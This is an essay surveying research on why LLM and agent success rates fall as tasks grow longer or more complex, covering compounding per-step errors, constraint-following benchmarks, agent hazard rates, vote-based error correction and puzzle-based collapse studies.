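| 99% | 67% | 69 |
| 95% | 13% | 14 |
| 90% | 1.5% | 7 |

If the invoices become messier and accuracy per entry falls from 99% to 90%, a manager who spot-checks single entries sees a mild decline, but the share of 40-entry ledgers with no errors falls from about two thirds to less than 2%.

The same arithmetic makes small improvements in per-step accuracy, p, valuable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) solves p^n = s to find the task length at which a model still succeeds with probability s, n = ln s / ln p. When p is close to 1, the model succeeds half the time at a length of about 0.69/(1 − p), so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can handle tasks ten times as long. On a benchmark of short questions, the same improvement would appear as a rise from 99% to 99.9%.

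However, p^n falls fairly gradually as the task gets longer. If the error rate per step is constant, success drops from 90% to 10% only when the task becomes about 22 times longer, whatever the value of p. So if a model's success drops from 90% to 10% when a task grows by a quarter, its accuracy per step must be falling too.

The result also depends on what counts as a step. If each token of a 2,000-token answer had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, only 14% of answers would be fully correct. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that this way of counting is misleading, because only 5–10% of tokens are real decisions and the rest follow almost automatically from the context. If only 100 of the 2,000 tokens had the 0.1% risk and the others had almost none, 90% of answers would be fully correct.

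### Up to twelve instructions at once

Error rates compound across conditions that must all hold at once, just as they do across steps in a sequence. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, August 2026) contains the most detailed measurement of this, the Constraint Saturation Evaluation. Vasileva asked 15 models to write short texts under 1 to 12 constraints drawn from 36 types. A prompt might ask for an essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e", with no word longer than eight characters, and containing the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". A program discarded combinations that no text could satisfy and shuffled the order of the rest.

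Fixed rules made all 369,753 constraint checks, so the grading did not depend on an AI judge that could lose track of the constraints as the tested models did. However, in a sample of failures on ordering puzzles, about 27% were correct answers in a list format that the checker could not read.

Averaged over all models, the pass rate for an individual constraint fell by about 8% of its value with each constraint added to the prompt. It followed the curve 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1), where k is the number of constraints. Vasileva fitted this curve on prompts with up to 8 constraints, and it predicted the pass rates for 9 to 12 constraints with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The share of prompts on which a model met every constraint fell much faster, from 71% at one constraint to 5.7% at eight and 1.4% at twelve.

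| Model | Pass rate per constraint, 1 in prompt | Pass rate per constraint, 8 in prompt | Constraints at which fewer than half of prompts pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 80% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 79% | 66% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 30% | 4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 64% | 46% | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 68% | 23% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62% | 43% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48% | 15% | 1 |

The limit rises quickly between generations. GPT-5.2 dropped below half at two constraints, and GPT-5.5 did so at seven. The panel doesn't include GPT-6 or Claude Fable models, so current leading models probably have a higher limit.

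In Vasileva's fit for whole prompts, success falls exponentially with the number of constraints, k. The fit is e^(−0.376k) plus a floor of 0.3%, so each constraint from the second onward removes about 31% of the remaining success. The largest losses in percentage points come at the start, with no plateau before the fall. Vasileva calls this collapse a phase transition, but that term suggests little change followed by a sudden shift, as when cooling water freezes. GPT-5.5 comes closest to having a plateau, since it still passes at least half of prompts with six constraints, but even its pass rate per constraint falls steadily from 98% with one constraint to 80% with eight.

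### Why the average rate cannot simply be multiplied

She concludes that failures on different constraints are nearly independent, so the chance of passing a whole prompt is roughly the product of the pass rates for each constraint. At eight constraints the average pass rate per constraint was 41%, which would predict that models pass 0.41^8, or 0.08%, of the prompts. Yet they passed 5.7%, about 70 times as many.

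Differences among models explain part of the gap. GPT-5.5 passed 80% of individual constraints at this level, which implies a success rate of about 17% on all eight (0.80^8). The same calculation gives well under 1% for most of the other models. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power and averaging the results gives 1.5%, with most of the expected successes coming from GPT-5.5.

Much of the remainder probably comes from differences among prompts. Models avoided a forbidden word 90% of the time but seldom hit an exact character count, so their chance of passing a prompt depends heavily on which constraints it contains. Suppose a model met each constraint 70% of the time in half of all prompts and 12% of the time in the other half. The average would still be 41%, but the model would pass 2.9% of prompts, because it would meet all eight constraints in 5.8% (0.70^8) of the easier half and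 in almost none of the harder half.

Some failures also occur together. A text with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that depends on sentence count. DeepSeek V4 Pro left out the required answer markers in about 27% of its responses, so the checker scored its working notes along with its answer, and those responses tended to fail every rule at once. Such clustered failures lower the average pass rate a lot but affect relatively few prompts.

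Vasileva reports that results converge to the prediction that assumes independence at twelve constraints, exceeding it by only 1 percentage point. But the success rate there is 1.4%, so the prediction must be about 0.4%, and models still succeeded more than three times as often as predicted. Multiplication explains well why whole-prompt success falls so much faster than the separate rates, but it gives a poor estimate of the success rate when calculated from one overall average.

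### Planning, self-correction and retries

Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models. Asking the model to plan before writing had no consistent effect, and GPT-5.5's limit fell from eight constraints to seven. Asking the model to check and revise its own text raised GPT-5.5's success rate by 3.7 percentage points and DeepSeek's by 11.5, but had no effect on Claude 4.7 Opus's. Giving the model five attempts per prompt, and counting a success if any one passed, raised the rate by at most 22 to 24 points, whereas independent attempts would have raised it by 51 to 54. The five texts were almost always different, but they tended to fail on the same prompts.

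Increasing DeepSeek's output token allowance, without changing the method, raised its limit from three constraints to five. Part of its apparent weakness with many constraints was therefore a shortage of tokens.

The tests tend to use rules that a program can check, many of which resemble word games more than office work. Business prompts usually require a suitable tone and accurate facts, and it is unknown how quickly errors in these compound.

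### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

Researchers usually can't list or count the steps in a long task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) instead measured a task's length by how long it would take a human, as METR does. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each second. The chance of success on a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is the agent's half-life and equals METR's 50% time horizon. Doubling a task's length therefore squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks.

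The model can be tested against METR's data. It predicts that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 of the 50% horizon, so the 50% horizon should be 3.1 times as long.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | h | 0.322h | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| o3 | 92 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 25 min | 5.5 |

Ord considered the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data. The difference matters more in practice for GPT-5, because a constant error rate would give it an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, while the measured horizon is 25 minutes. All the measured ratios are above 3.1, so agents do worse on short tasks and better on long ones than their half-life implies.

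One explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, has since adopted this view and no longer assumes a constant failure rate. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success curves of this kind cannot establish it, because they compare different tasks rather than following one task from start to finish.

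A made-up example shows the difficulty. Half of all tasks are hard, and the agent's half-life on them is 10 minutes. The other half are easy, with a half-life of 160 minutes. Its overall success rate is 73% on 10-minute tasks, 39% on 60-minute tasks and 37% on 70-minute tasks. These rates suggest that 27% of attempts fail in the first ten minutes, and that only 5% of those still going after an hour fail in the next ten. The agent's failure rate is constant on each task, but it appears to fall over time because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy group. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original essay.

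Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations because they show how much tasks differ. Zhao uses another team's results from METR's repeated runs to estimate how failures accumulate, and the estimate suggests that the failure rate rises during a task. By this estimate, doubling a task's length roughly triples the accumulated risk, whereas a constant rate would double it. The calculation assumes that the early steps of a long task are as easy as they would be on their own.

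Zhao then tested that assumption and found it false for two small open models. Each problem was a chain of sums in which every answer fed into the next, and the 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. With gpt-oss-20b, doubling the chain from 48 steps to 96 lowered success on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to cause much of the loss, even though they added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B.

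So p can depend on n. For these two models, p^n overestimates success on long tasks if p was measured on short ones. A frontier model may well cope with a few hundred extra tokens, but the experiment shows why a company should measure accuracy per step at the length it plans to use.

### Errors that breed errors

An agent's earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test, completed 15 turns without error less than half the time. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, its chance of an error-free run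 would have taken 69 turns to fall to half.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the small models were less accurate than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed nearly perfect with an error-free history. But accuracy fell in both groups as the share of wrong totals rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest it happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has been going, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

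Self-conditioning matters for work that can survive a few mistakes. An agent that errs once in 50 steps and then recovers may still deliver something useful, but one whose first error leads to a string of others won't. When work earns partial credit, self-conditioning therefore makes a gradual decline more abrupt. It doesn't change the chance of a perfect run, because it starts only after the first error.

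On this task, Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped the models that did not reason. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals worked less well, because the rechecking filled the context and introduced new errors.

Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in one turn. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one every 10,000 steps. These models are from 2025, and newer ones can probably complete more steps.

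The evidence from real agents is less clear. The researchers read annotated records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, with agents repeating an early mistake until they ran out of options. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it never understood the task, and the record would look the same.

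### Is the cliff a product of the scoring?

All-or-nothing scoring steepens a success curve, so some reported cliffs may reflect the scoring more than the model. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known form of this argument, in response to reports that language models suddenly acquire abilities, such as arithmetic, once they reach a certain size. If accuracy per digit rises from 60% to 80% to 95% as models grow, the share of ten-digit answers with every digit right rises from 0.6% to 11% to 60%, which looks like a sudden gain. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

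People often need the whole answer to be right. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number can go to the wrong account, and a program with one broken line may not run. Partial credit can be seriously misleading in such cases. When Vasileva asked models for texts in which no word appeared twice, they scored 79% on a scale that gave partial credit for near misses, but only 28% of the texts followed the rule.

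The two positions concern different questions. A model's fitness for use depends on the score that matches the user's needs, which for many users is all-or-nothing success on the whole task. A steep fall in that score is weak evidence that something inside the model changed abruptly, and accuracy per step is better evidence. A company should record both measures, because accuracy per step gives earlier warning. In 40-step tasks, a drop from 99.9% to 99% accuracy per step lowers whole-task success by almost 30 percentage points, and anyone who knows the number of steps can calculate this loss before it happens. If accuracy per step itself collapses, as it may in some puzzles, the scoring rule cannot fully explain the sudden failure.

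### Breaking the chain with checks and votes

The formula p^n assumes that no error is repaired. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of getting each of 40 steps right, and a test after every step catches 90% of its errors and never rejects correct work. If the agent redoes each rejected step until it passes, with the same 95% chance on each try, its chance of getting the whole task right rises from 13% to 81%.

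With a perfect test only at the end, the agent would need almost eight full attempts on average, or about 310 steps. Adding a perfect test after each step would reduce that to about 42 steps.

Many steps have no such test, but a system can ask a model the same question several times and compare the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built MAKER on this principle. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. Unaided models had earlier gone wrong within a few hundred moves.

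MAKER gives each move to a separate model call, which receives only the information it needs for that move. Since no call sees a long history, length and earlier mistakes cannot lower its accuracy. The system collects answers for each move until one leads every other by a set number of votes, d. It also discards badly formatted responses, because a model that gets the format wrong is more likely to have reasoned wrongly too.

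If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d). The effect is large for the weakest agent in the first table, which has p = 0.90.

| Required lead d | Success rate per step | Success rate over 40 steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 90% | 1.5% | 1 |
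| 2 | 98.8% | 61% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 99.86% | 95% | 3.7 |
| 4 | 99.98% | 99% | 5.0 |

If each vote has a 99% chance of being correct, requiring a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of making all 1,048,575 moves correctly, and requiring a lead of four gives a 99% chance. Each extra vote in the required lead divides the error rate per move by about 99, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. MAKER completed the full puzzle without error, using relatively small models that do not reason at length before answering.

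Voting has to take place on small steps, because a model that is 99% accurate per move gets a block of 1,000 moves entirely right about once in 23,000 tries, which leaves almost no correct blocks to vote for. The right answer must also be the most likely one. If the model is right 40% of the time on a step and all the wrong votes agree, requiring a three-vote lead lowers the success rate for that step from 40% to 23%.

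The votes must also be reasonably independent, which is harder to achieve on real tasks than on the Towers of Hanoi. Vasileva's repeated attempts shared many failures, and Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting gave Gemma3-12B only marginal gains on the running total. Most projects also don't come as a list of tiny steps whose answers can be compared exactly. Meyerson and colleagues divided the task into moves themselves, and they treat finding a good division automatically as an open problem. Their result shows that compounding does not set a fixed limit on task length, at least for work that someone can divide this way.

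Voting lets the system tolerate far more error, but it also makes success collapse over a much smaller proportional increase in the error rate. Without voting, success on a 40-step task falls from 90% to 10% as the error rate per step rises from 0.26% to 5.6%, a factor of more than 20. With a required lead of three votes, the same fall happens as the error rate rises from 12% to 28%, a factor of 2.3. Doubling the error rate from 12% to 24% then cuts success from 90% to 29%.

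Disagreement among votes can warn of sudden failure. When an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, raising the error rate from 1% to 5% leaves success above 99%, but the share of steps with split votes rises from 3% to 14%. An operator who records only finished tasks would miss this shrinking margin for error. Split votes give no warning when the model repeats the same wrong answer every time.

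## Collapse when a task exceeds what the model can keep track of

If every step of a task is equally hard and the model rarely errs on any one step, its success rate on the whole task declines fairly gradually as the task gets longer. But a bigger task often makes each step harder, because the model has to keep track of more objects, rules or half-finished subgoals at once. If a model can track only so much, its accuracy per step may collapse once a task exceeds that limit, and its success rate on the whole task will collapse as a result.

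### Apple's puzzle experiments

The best-known evidence for such a collapse comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. Reasoning models write long working notes before they answer.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
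| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents over a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for n = 3, then roughly in proportion to n |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n stacked blocks into a given order | Roughly in proportion to n |

The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, all from early 2025. The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A program checked every move and failed any answer that contained an illegal one.

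On all four puzzles, accuracy fell as the puzzle got larger and was almost zero beyond a threshold that depended on the model and the puzzle. On Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at 7 or 8 disks. Versions of the same models that did not write long working notes did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, did worse on medium ones, and also scored zero on the largest. The number of moves did not predict which puzzles were hard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11.

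The models' reasoning grew longer as the puzzles grew, but near the collapse it became shorter again, although most of the token allowance was still unused. This shortening was strongest in o3-mini and weakest in Claude. A token counter would therefore have shown ample spare capacity on the puzzles that the models could no longer solve.

Shojaee and colleagues also tried adding a solution method to the prompt, and the models collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. They concluded that the models have trouble carrying out steps as well as finding them. This conclusion is fair for Tower of Hanoi, where the prompt contained the standard recursive procedure. It is weaker for Checker Jumping, because the algorithm in that prompt was a trial-and-error search, so a model following it would still have had to search for the solution.

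### The replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, argued that the collapse came from the design of the tests. The clearest mistake was in River Crossing. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Apple's researchers had tested such cases and counted them as failures. Their revised paper omits these cases and notes that the models mostly failed starting at three pairs, which is solvable.

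Lawsen also objected that long answers don't fit within the output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit has room for the 4,095 moves that 12 disks require but not for the 8,191 that 13 require. The limit explains failures only on the largest towers, since 8 disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that most models collapsed well before the limit and suggested that the models cut their answers short anyway, citing one output with a note about stopping to avoid becoming too long.

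The revised Apple paper gives good evidence that the models were not only saving space. With 8 disks, the first illegal move usually came around move 40 or 50, and with 10 disks around move 100 of 1,023. If the models had only been saving space, the moves they did list would have been correct.

In one test, Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a short program that prints the moves for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. They nearly always wrote a correct program in under 5,000 tokens, though there were few trials. The models evidently know the method. But a program keeps track of the disks in the computer's memory, so the test does not show that a model can keep track of them itself. An agent that can run code could still get past this limit by writing and running such a program.

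In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each size ten times. To rule out output length as the cause of failure, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They had difficulty from 4 disks, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

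In River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini handled 100 pairs with a boat for four people once the researchers used only solvable cases. Its hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, which leave very few safe ways across. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of load in this puzzle, and plotting performance against it shows little about how much the model can track.

### Answers that break off

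The dispute over output limits is part of a wider problem in interpreting success curves. A wrong answer and an answer that stops before reaching a conclusion both score zero, but they have different causes.

Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, counted cut-off responses and wrong answers separately for three Qwen and two DeepSeek models, with extended reasoning switched off. Under a limit of 2,048 tokens, the Qwen models produced 450 responses to competition mathematics problems, and an automatic checker did not accept 77 of them. Of those 77, 49 (nearly two thirds) had hit the limit before stating a final answer, and 24 were complete answers that the checker marked wrong. The DeepSeek models hit the limit without a final answer in only 5 of 300 cases. When Yang and Hou reran the same models on the same problems with a limit of 8,192 tokens, all five of those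 cases ended with a final answer, and the checker accepted three.

A fixed token limit can make accuracy fall suddenly without any failure of reasoning. With 64,000 tokens, even a model that never made a mistake would drop from 100% to zero between 12 and 13 disks. Raising the limit can test for this. A drop caused by cut-offs will move to a larger puzzle, as happened when Vasileva gave DeepSeek V4 Pro more tokens, while a drop caused by losing track of the puzzle should stay at roughly the same number of disks.

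The checker can also be wrong. Yang and Hou gave three AI judges 164 mathematics answers, mostly from DeepSeek, that the checker had not accepted, and the judges unanimously rated 118 of them correct. Puzzles like Tower of Hanoi can be checked more reliably because a program can replay the moves, although it still has to be able to parse the answer.

### Newer models on the same kind of puzzle

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested later models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, in April 2026 on nine puzzles, three of which came from the Apple study. Each puzzle had five or six levels of difficulty. The researchers sorted the answers into passes, fails (readable answers that break a rule) and collapses (incomplete or unreadable answers).

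GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of its tests and almost never collapsed, and Gemini 3 Pro passed more than 70%. Nearly half of Kimi K2 Thinking's answers were collapses. A program could therefore still read and check the stronger models' wrong answers. No model was the most robust on every puzzle.

| Puzzle | Results by level |
|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | All six models passed levels 1 and 2; only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 held up at level 4 |
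| Water jugs (measure an exact volume with two jugs) | All passed through level 3, only Gemini 3 Pro passed level 4, and none passed level 5 |
| Boolean satisfiability (find true/false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions) | Most failed from level 3; GPT-5 Pro passed through level 6 |
| Rubik's Cube | All passed through level 3; only DeepSeek V3.2 passed level 6 |
| Sudoku | Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking passed level 1, and hardly any model passed a higher level |

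The average pass rate fell most between levels 3 and 4, which Utsho and colleagues compare to a phase transition. They define the collapse threshold as the point where the success curve is steepest. Every declining curve has a steepest point, so this method would find a threshold in almost any data, even if the decline were gradual. The researchers also ranked the levels themselves, so the step from 3 to 4 may be a bigger increase in difficulty than the step from 2 to 3. The paper doesn't report the number of runs per level.

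Their interpretation is also open to doubt. They expected a model that follows an algorithm to decline gradually and one that relies on patterns it has seen to collapse abruptly. But a calculator with an eight-digit display follows an exact procedure and still fails abruptly on sums that need nine digits. An abrupt failure may therefore indicate a limit on working space without showing what kind of reasoning the model was doing.

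The GPT-6 and Claude Fable models came out after this study and probably get further on these puzzles. The study shows that a newer model can move the boundary a long way on one puzzle and hardly at all on another.

### How steep a fall can compounding explain?

Tower of Hanoi is a poor puzzle for telling whether a model fails because it can't keep track of a larger puzzle or because more moves give it more chances to make an error. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the success rate if the error rate per move stays constant.

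In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its runs with 8 disks and none with 9. If its error rate had stayed constant at about 0.67% per move, it should have solved about 3% of runs with 9 disks. There would then be about a 43% chance of all 25 runs failing, so the drop to zero needs no special explanation. At the same error rate, half of all first errors would occur within the first 104 moves, which is close to where the Apple researchers typically found them with 10 disks.

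A constant error rate per move explains Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results less well. Claude solved 5 disks almost every time. Even if that meant only 90% of the time, a constant error rate would predict 42% success with 8 disks, but Claude's actual accuracy there was near zero. Its error rate per move must therefore have risen as the tower grew. Shojaee and colleagues also found that Claude sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, although it got past move 100 with 10. This is weaker evidence of a rising error rate, because the position of the first error varies a lot between runs even when the error rate is constant.

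The Apple researchers also tested whether randomness in how a model picks its words could cause the collapse. They set R1's temperature to zero, so that it always chose the most probable next token, and it collapsed at 8 disks instead of 9. This makes random sampling an unlikely cause, but it does not rule out compounding errors, since a model's most probable next move can also be wrong. The test is also small, because each number of disks has only one starting position, so repeated runs at temperature zero amount to little more than a single run.

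The squaring rule gives a simple check for other experiments. If each unit of load adds the same risk of failure, doubling the load lowers the success rate from x to x², a fall of at most 25 percentage points (from 50% to 25%). Averaging over tasks of different difficulty cannot produce a bigger fall. If success drops by more than 25 points when the load doubles, the risk per unit of load must be rising.

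### When an agent's record of the world goes wrong

An experiment that varies the number of things to track but fixes the number of steps allowed is more informative than Tower of Hanoi. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) reports such an experiment in three simulated worlds. An agent moves objects between rooms and containers in StatefulPuzzle, finds its way through locked doors in GraphNav, and runs software tools that depend on one another's results in ToolDAG.

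Song and Cai used two main load variables. *State size* is how many things the agent must track, such as rooms, containers and objects. *State dependency* is how many conditions must hold before an action is allowed, such as having the right key. They tested state sizes of 5, 10, 20 and 40 with dependencies of 1, 2, 4 and 6. They ran each of the 16 combinations 100 times, with at most 40 steps per run. The main model was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

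The agent kept a written record of the world. At each step, one model call used the record to choose an action, and another used the result to update the record. The simulator stored the true state, so Song and Cai could check the record against it at every step.

They defined a critical point as the smallest tested size s that meets three conditions:

p(s) ≤ α, p(s⁻) ≥ β and p(s⁻) − p(s) ≥ δ

Here p is the success rate, s⁻ is the next smaller size tested, α is a low success rate, β is a high one and δ is the minimum drop. Unlike the steepest-point definition, this one does not always give a threshold, because a gentle curve never meets all three conditions. A separate statistical test required good evidence that success fell by more than 30 percentage points between neighboring cells.

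In StatefulPuzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time at size 5, less often at size 10 and never at size 20 or 40. If each object added the same risk of failure, success would fall much more slowly. The perfect score in 100 runs at size 5 suggests a true success rate of at least about 97%, which would drop only to about 89% at size 20, with four times as many objects. Part of the drop may come from the 40-step limit, because unfinished runs also counted as failures and larger worlds may take longer to complete.

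A finer scan with a dependency of 1 gave these critical sizes:

| Model | Estimated critical state size |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 18.9 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.8 |

This ranking does not support Song and Cai's claim that stronger models reach the boundary later. GPT-4o mini is the smaller version of GPT-4o, and both are more than a year older than Claude Haiku 4.5. The critical size may depend as much on how well a model handles this way of keeping records as on its general ability. None of the four was a leading model in 2026.

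A "cliff" on the main grid can still be a gradual decline, because the grid doubles the state size at each step. A fall in success from 90% to 10% within one doubling corresponds to a steepness of b ≈ 6.3, far above the 0.8 to 0.9 of METR's curves, but an operator who added one object at a time would still see success decline over several additions.

Song and Cai chose StatefulPuzzle as their main world partly because it showed large drops. In a pilot, a world qualified only if both test models lost at least 20 points between two neighboring levels, and only StatefulPuzzle met all the criteria. The pilot used ten runs per level, so the difference between two levels has a standard error of up to 22 points, and chance could produce a 20-point drop. This probably had a limited effect on the results, because the pilot varied dependency, whereas the clearest collapse came from state size, and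 the two rejected worlds also went from success to failure as the load grew.

### A two-step lead

Song and Cai then looked at failed runs near the boundary to see what went wrong first. They noted when the record's agreement with the true state, averaged over a short window, fell below 50%, and when the agent first tried an action the rules did not allow. The drop in agreement came first in 71% to 78% of these runs, depending on the world and model. The two happened at the same step in 22% to 26%, and the invalid action came first in at most 3%. In the typical run, agreement fell below 50% two steps before the first invalid action.

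An agent in this state makes choices that would be reasonable if its record were accurate. For example, if it has wrongly recorded that it holds a key, it will walk to the locked door. Someone who checks only whether each action is legal won't notice the error until the agent tries the door.

The agent's design makes this order likely, because the model call that chooses actions takes the record as input. The two-step lead comes from failed runs in a simulator that provides the true state, which operators of real agents seldom have.

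The record decayed gradually. For Claude Haiku 4.5 in StatefulPuzzle, average agreement was 84% three steps before the first invalid action, then fell to 68%, 51% and finally 39%. Errors seem to have accumulated in the record, rather than the model losing track of everything at once.

Song and Cai treat a sharp fall in success as evidence of a limit on capacity because they assume that accumulating errors would make success decline gradually as load rises. But accumulating errors can also produce a sharp fall if a higher load makes each update to the record less accurate. Suppose that each time the number of objects doubles, the accuracy of one update falls from 99.9% to 99% and then to 90%. Over 40 updates, the chance of an error-free record falls from 96% to 67% and then to 1.5%. At the highest load, the model almost always fails the task, even though nine out of ten updates are still correct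 and there is no fixed limit on the number of objects it can track.

### Why some tasks have no cliff

In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) compared how performance declines on different kinds of task. They tested 101 models on 44 tasks, using newly generated problems so that the models could not have memorized the answers.

| Task | What happened as problems grew |
|---|---|
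| Arithmetic and sorting on lists | Accuracy fell almost in a straight line |
| Sudoku and N-Queens (place N queens on a board so that none attacks another) | Accuracy dropped past a threshold |
| Tower of Hanoi | Most open models did well with 3 to 5 disks and failed completely with 6 or more |
| Graph coloring (color the points of a network so that linked points differ) | GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, fell only from 100% to 77% between 12 and 40 points |
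| Cryptarithmetic (replace letters with digits so that a sum works) | Accuracy often rose with longer words, for example from 78% to 90% for GPT-OSS |

Srivastava and colleagues found the same differences between tasks in GPT-5 and o3, even though these models scored much higher overall.

A likely explanation is that tasks differ in how much a model must keep track of at once. To add up a list, it needs only the running total and its place in the list, however long the list is. In Sudoku, each digit depends on a row, a column and a block, and a mistake may not become apparent until many cells later. The number of possible solutions probably matters too. A network can often be colored in many ways, so one unusual choice doesn't necessarily make the answer wrong. River Crossing was hardest for Gemini when there were few safe routes. In cryptarithmetic, longer words may give the model more clues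 about each letter.

The Sudoku results are weaker evidence for a threshold than they appear. Models scored 80% to 90% on 4×4 grids and less than 10% on 9×9 grids, but the larger grid has five times as many cells, so a curve with a steepness of only about 2.4 would produce that fall.

BeyondBench also tries to keep cut-off answers out of its results. If the expected answer would take up more than 85% of a model's output limit, the software repeatedly shrinks the problem by a fifth until the answer fits. This is fairer to models with short limits, but it can give them easier problems than other models get. For Tower of Hanoi, the estimate of answer length leaves out the tokens a model uses for reasoning, so a model that reasons at length may still reach its limit before finishing.

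Without access to tools, overall accuracy fell by about 17% for GPT-5 and 44% for the much smaller GPT-5 nano. This fits the idea that part of the problem is keeping track, since a program can store intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in its own text.

### Telling a capacity limit from compounding

The shape of a success curve can rule out a constant error rate, but it cannot show why the rate rises. To find the cause, researchers would have to vary the number of objects, the number of steps and the accuracy of the agent's record one at a time. For an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks with 10 objects and 40 steps, two simple explanations of its failures lead to different predictions.

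| Experiment | Errors accumulate at a constant rate | The agent can track at most 15 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Double the steps, with the same objects | Success falls to 81% | Success hardly changes |
| Double the objects, with the same steps | Success falls to 81%, if each object adds equal risk | Success falls to near zero |
| Use 20 objects and correct the record after every step | Success rises | Success stays near zero |
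| Find the first error in runs with 20 objects | Errors occur throughout the run | Errors occur near the start |

The third experiment is the most useful because it stops old errors from carrying over without shrinking the world. Song and Cai's simulator already stores the true state, so it could supply a corrected record at each step. If the agent succeeded with 20 objects under these conditions, accumulated mistakes would explain its earlier failures. If it still chose invalid actions, the world would be too large for it to handle even with an accurate description.

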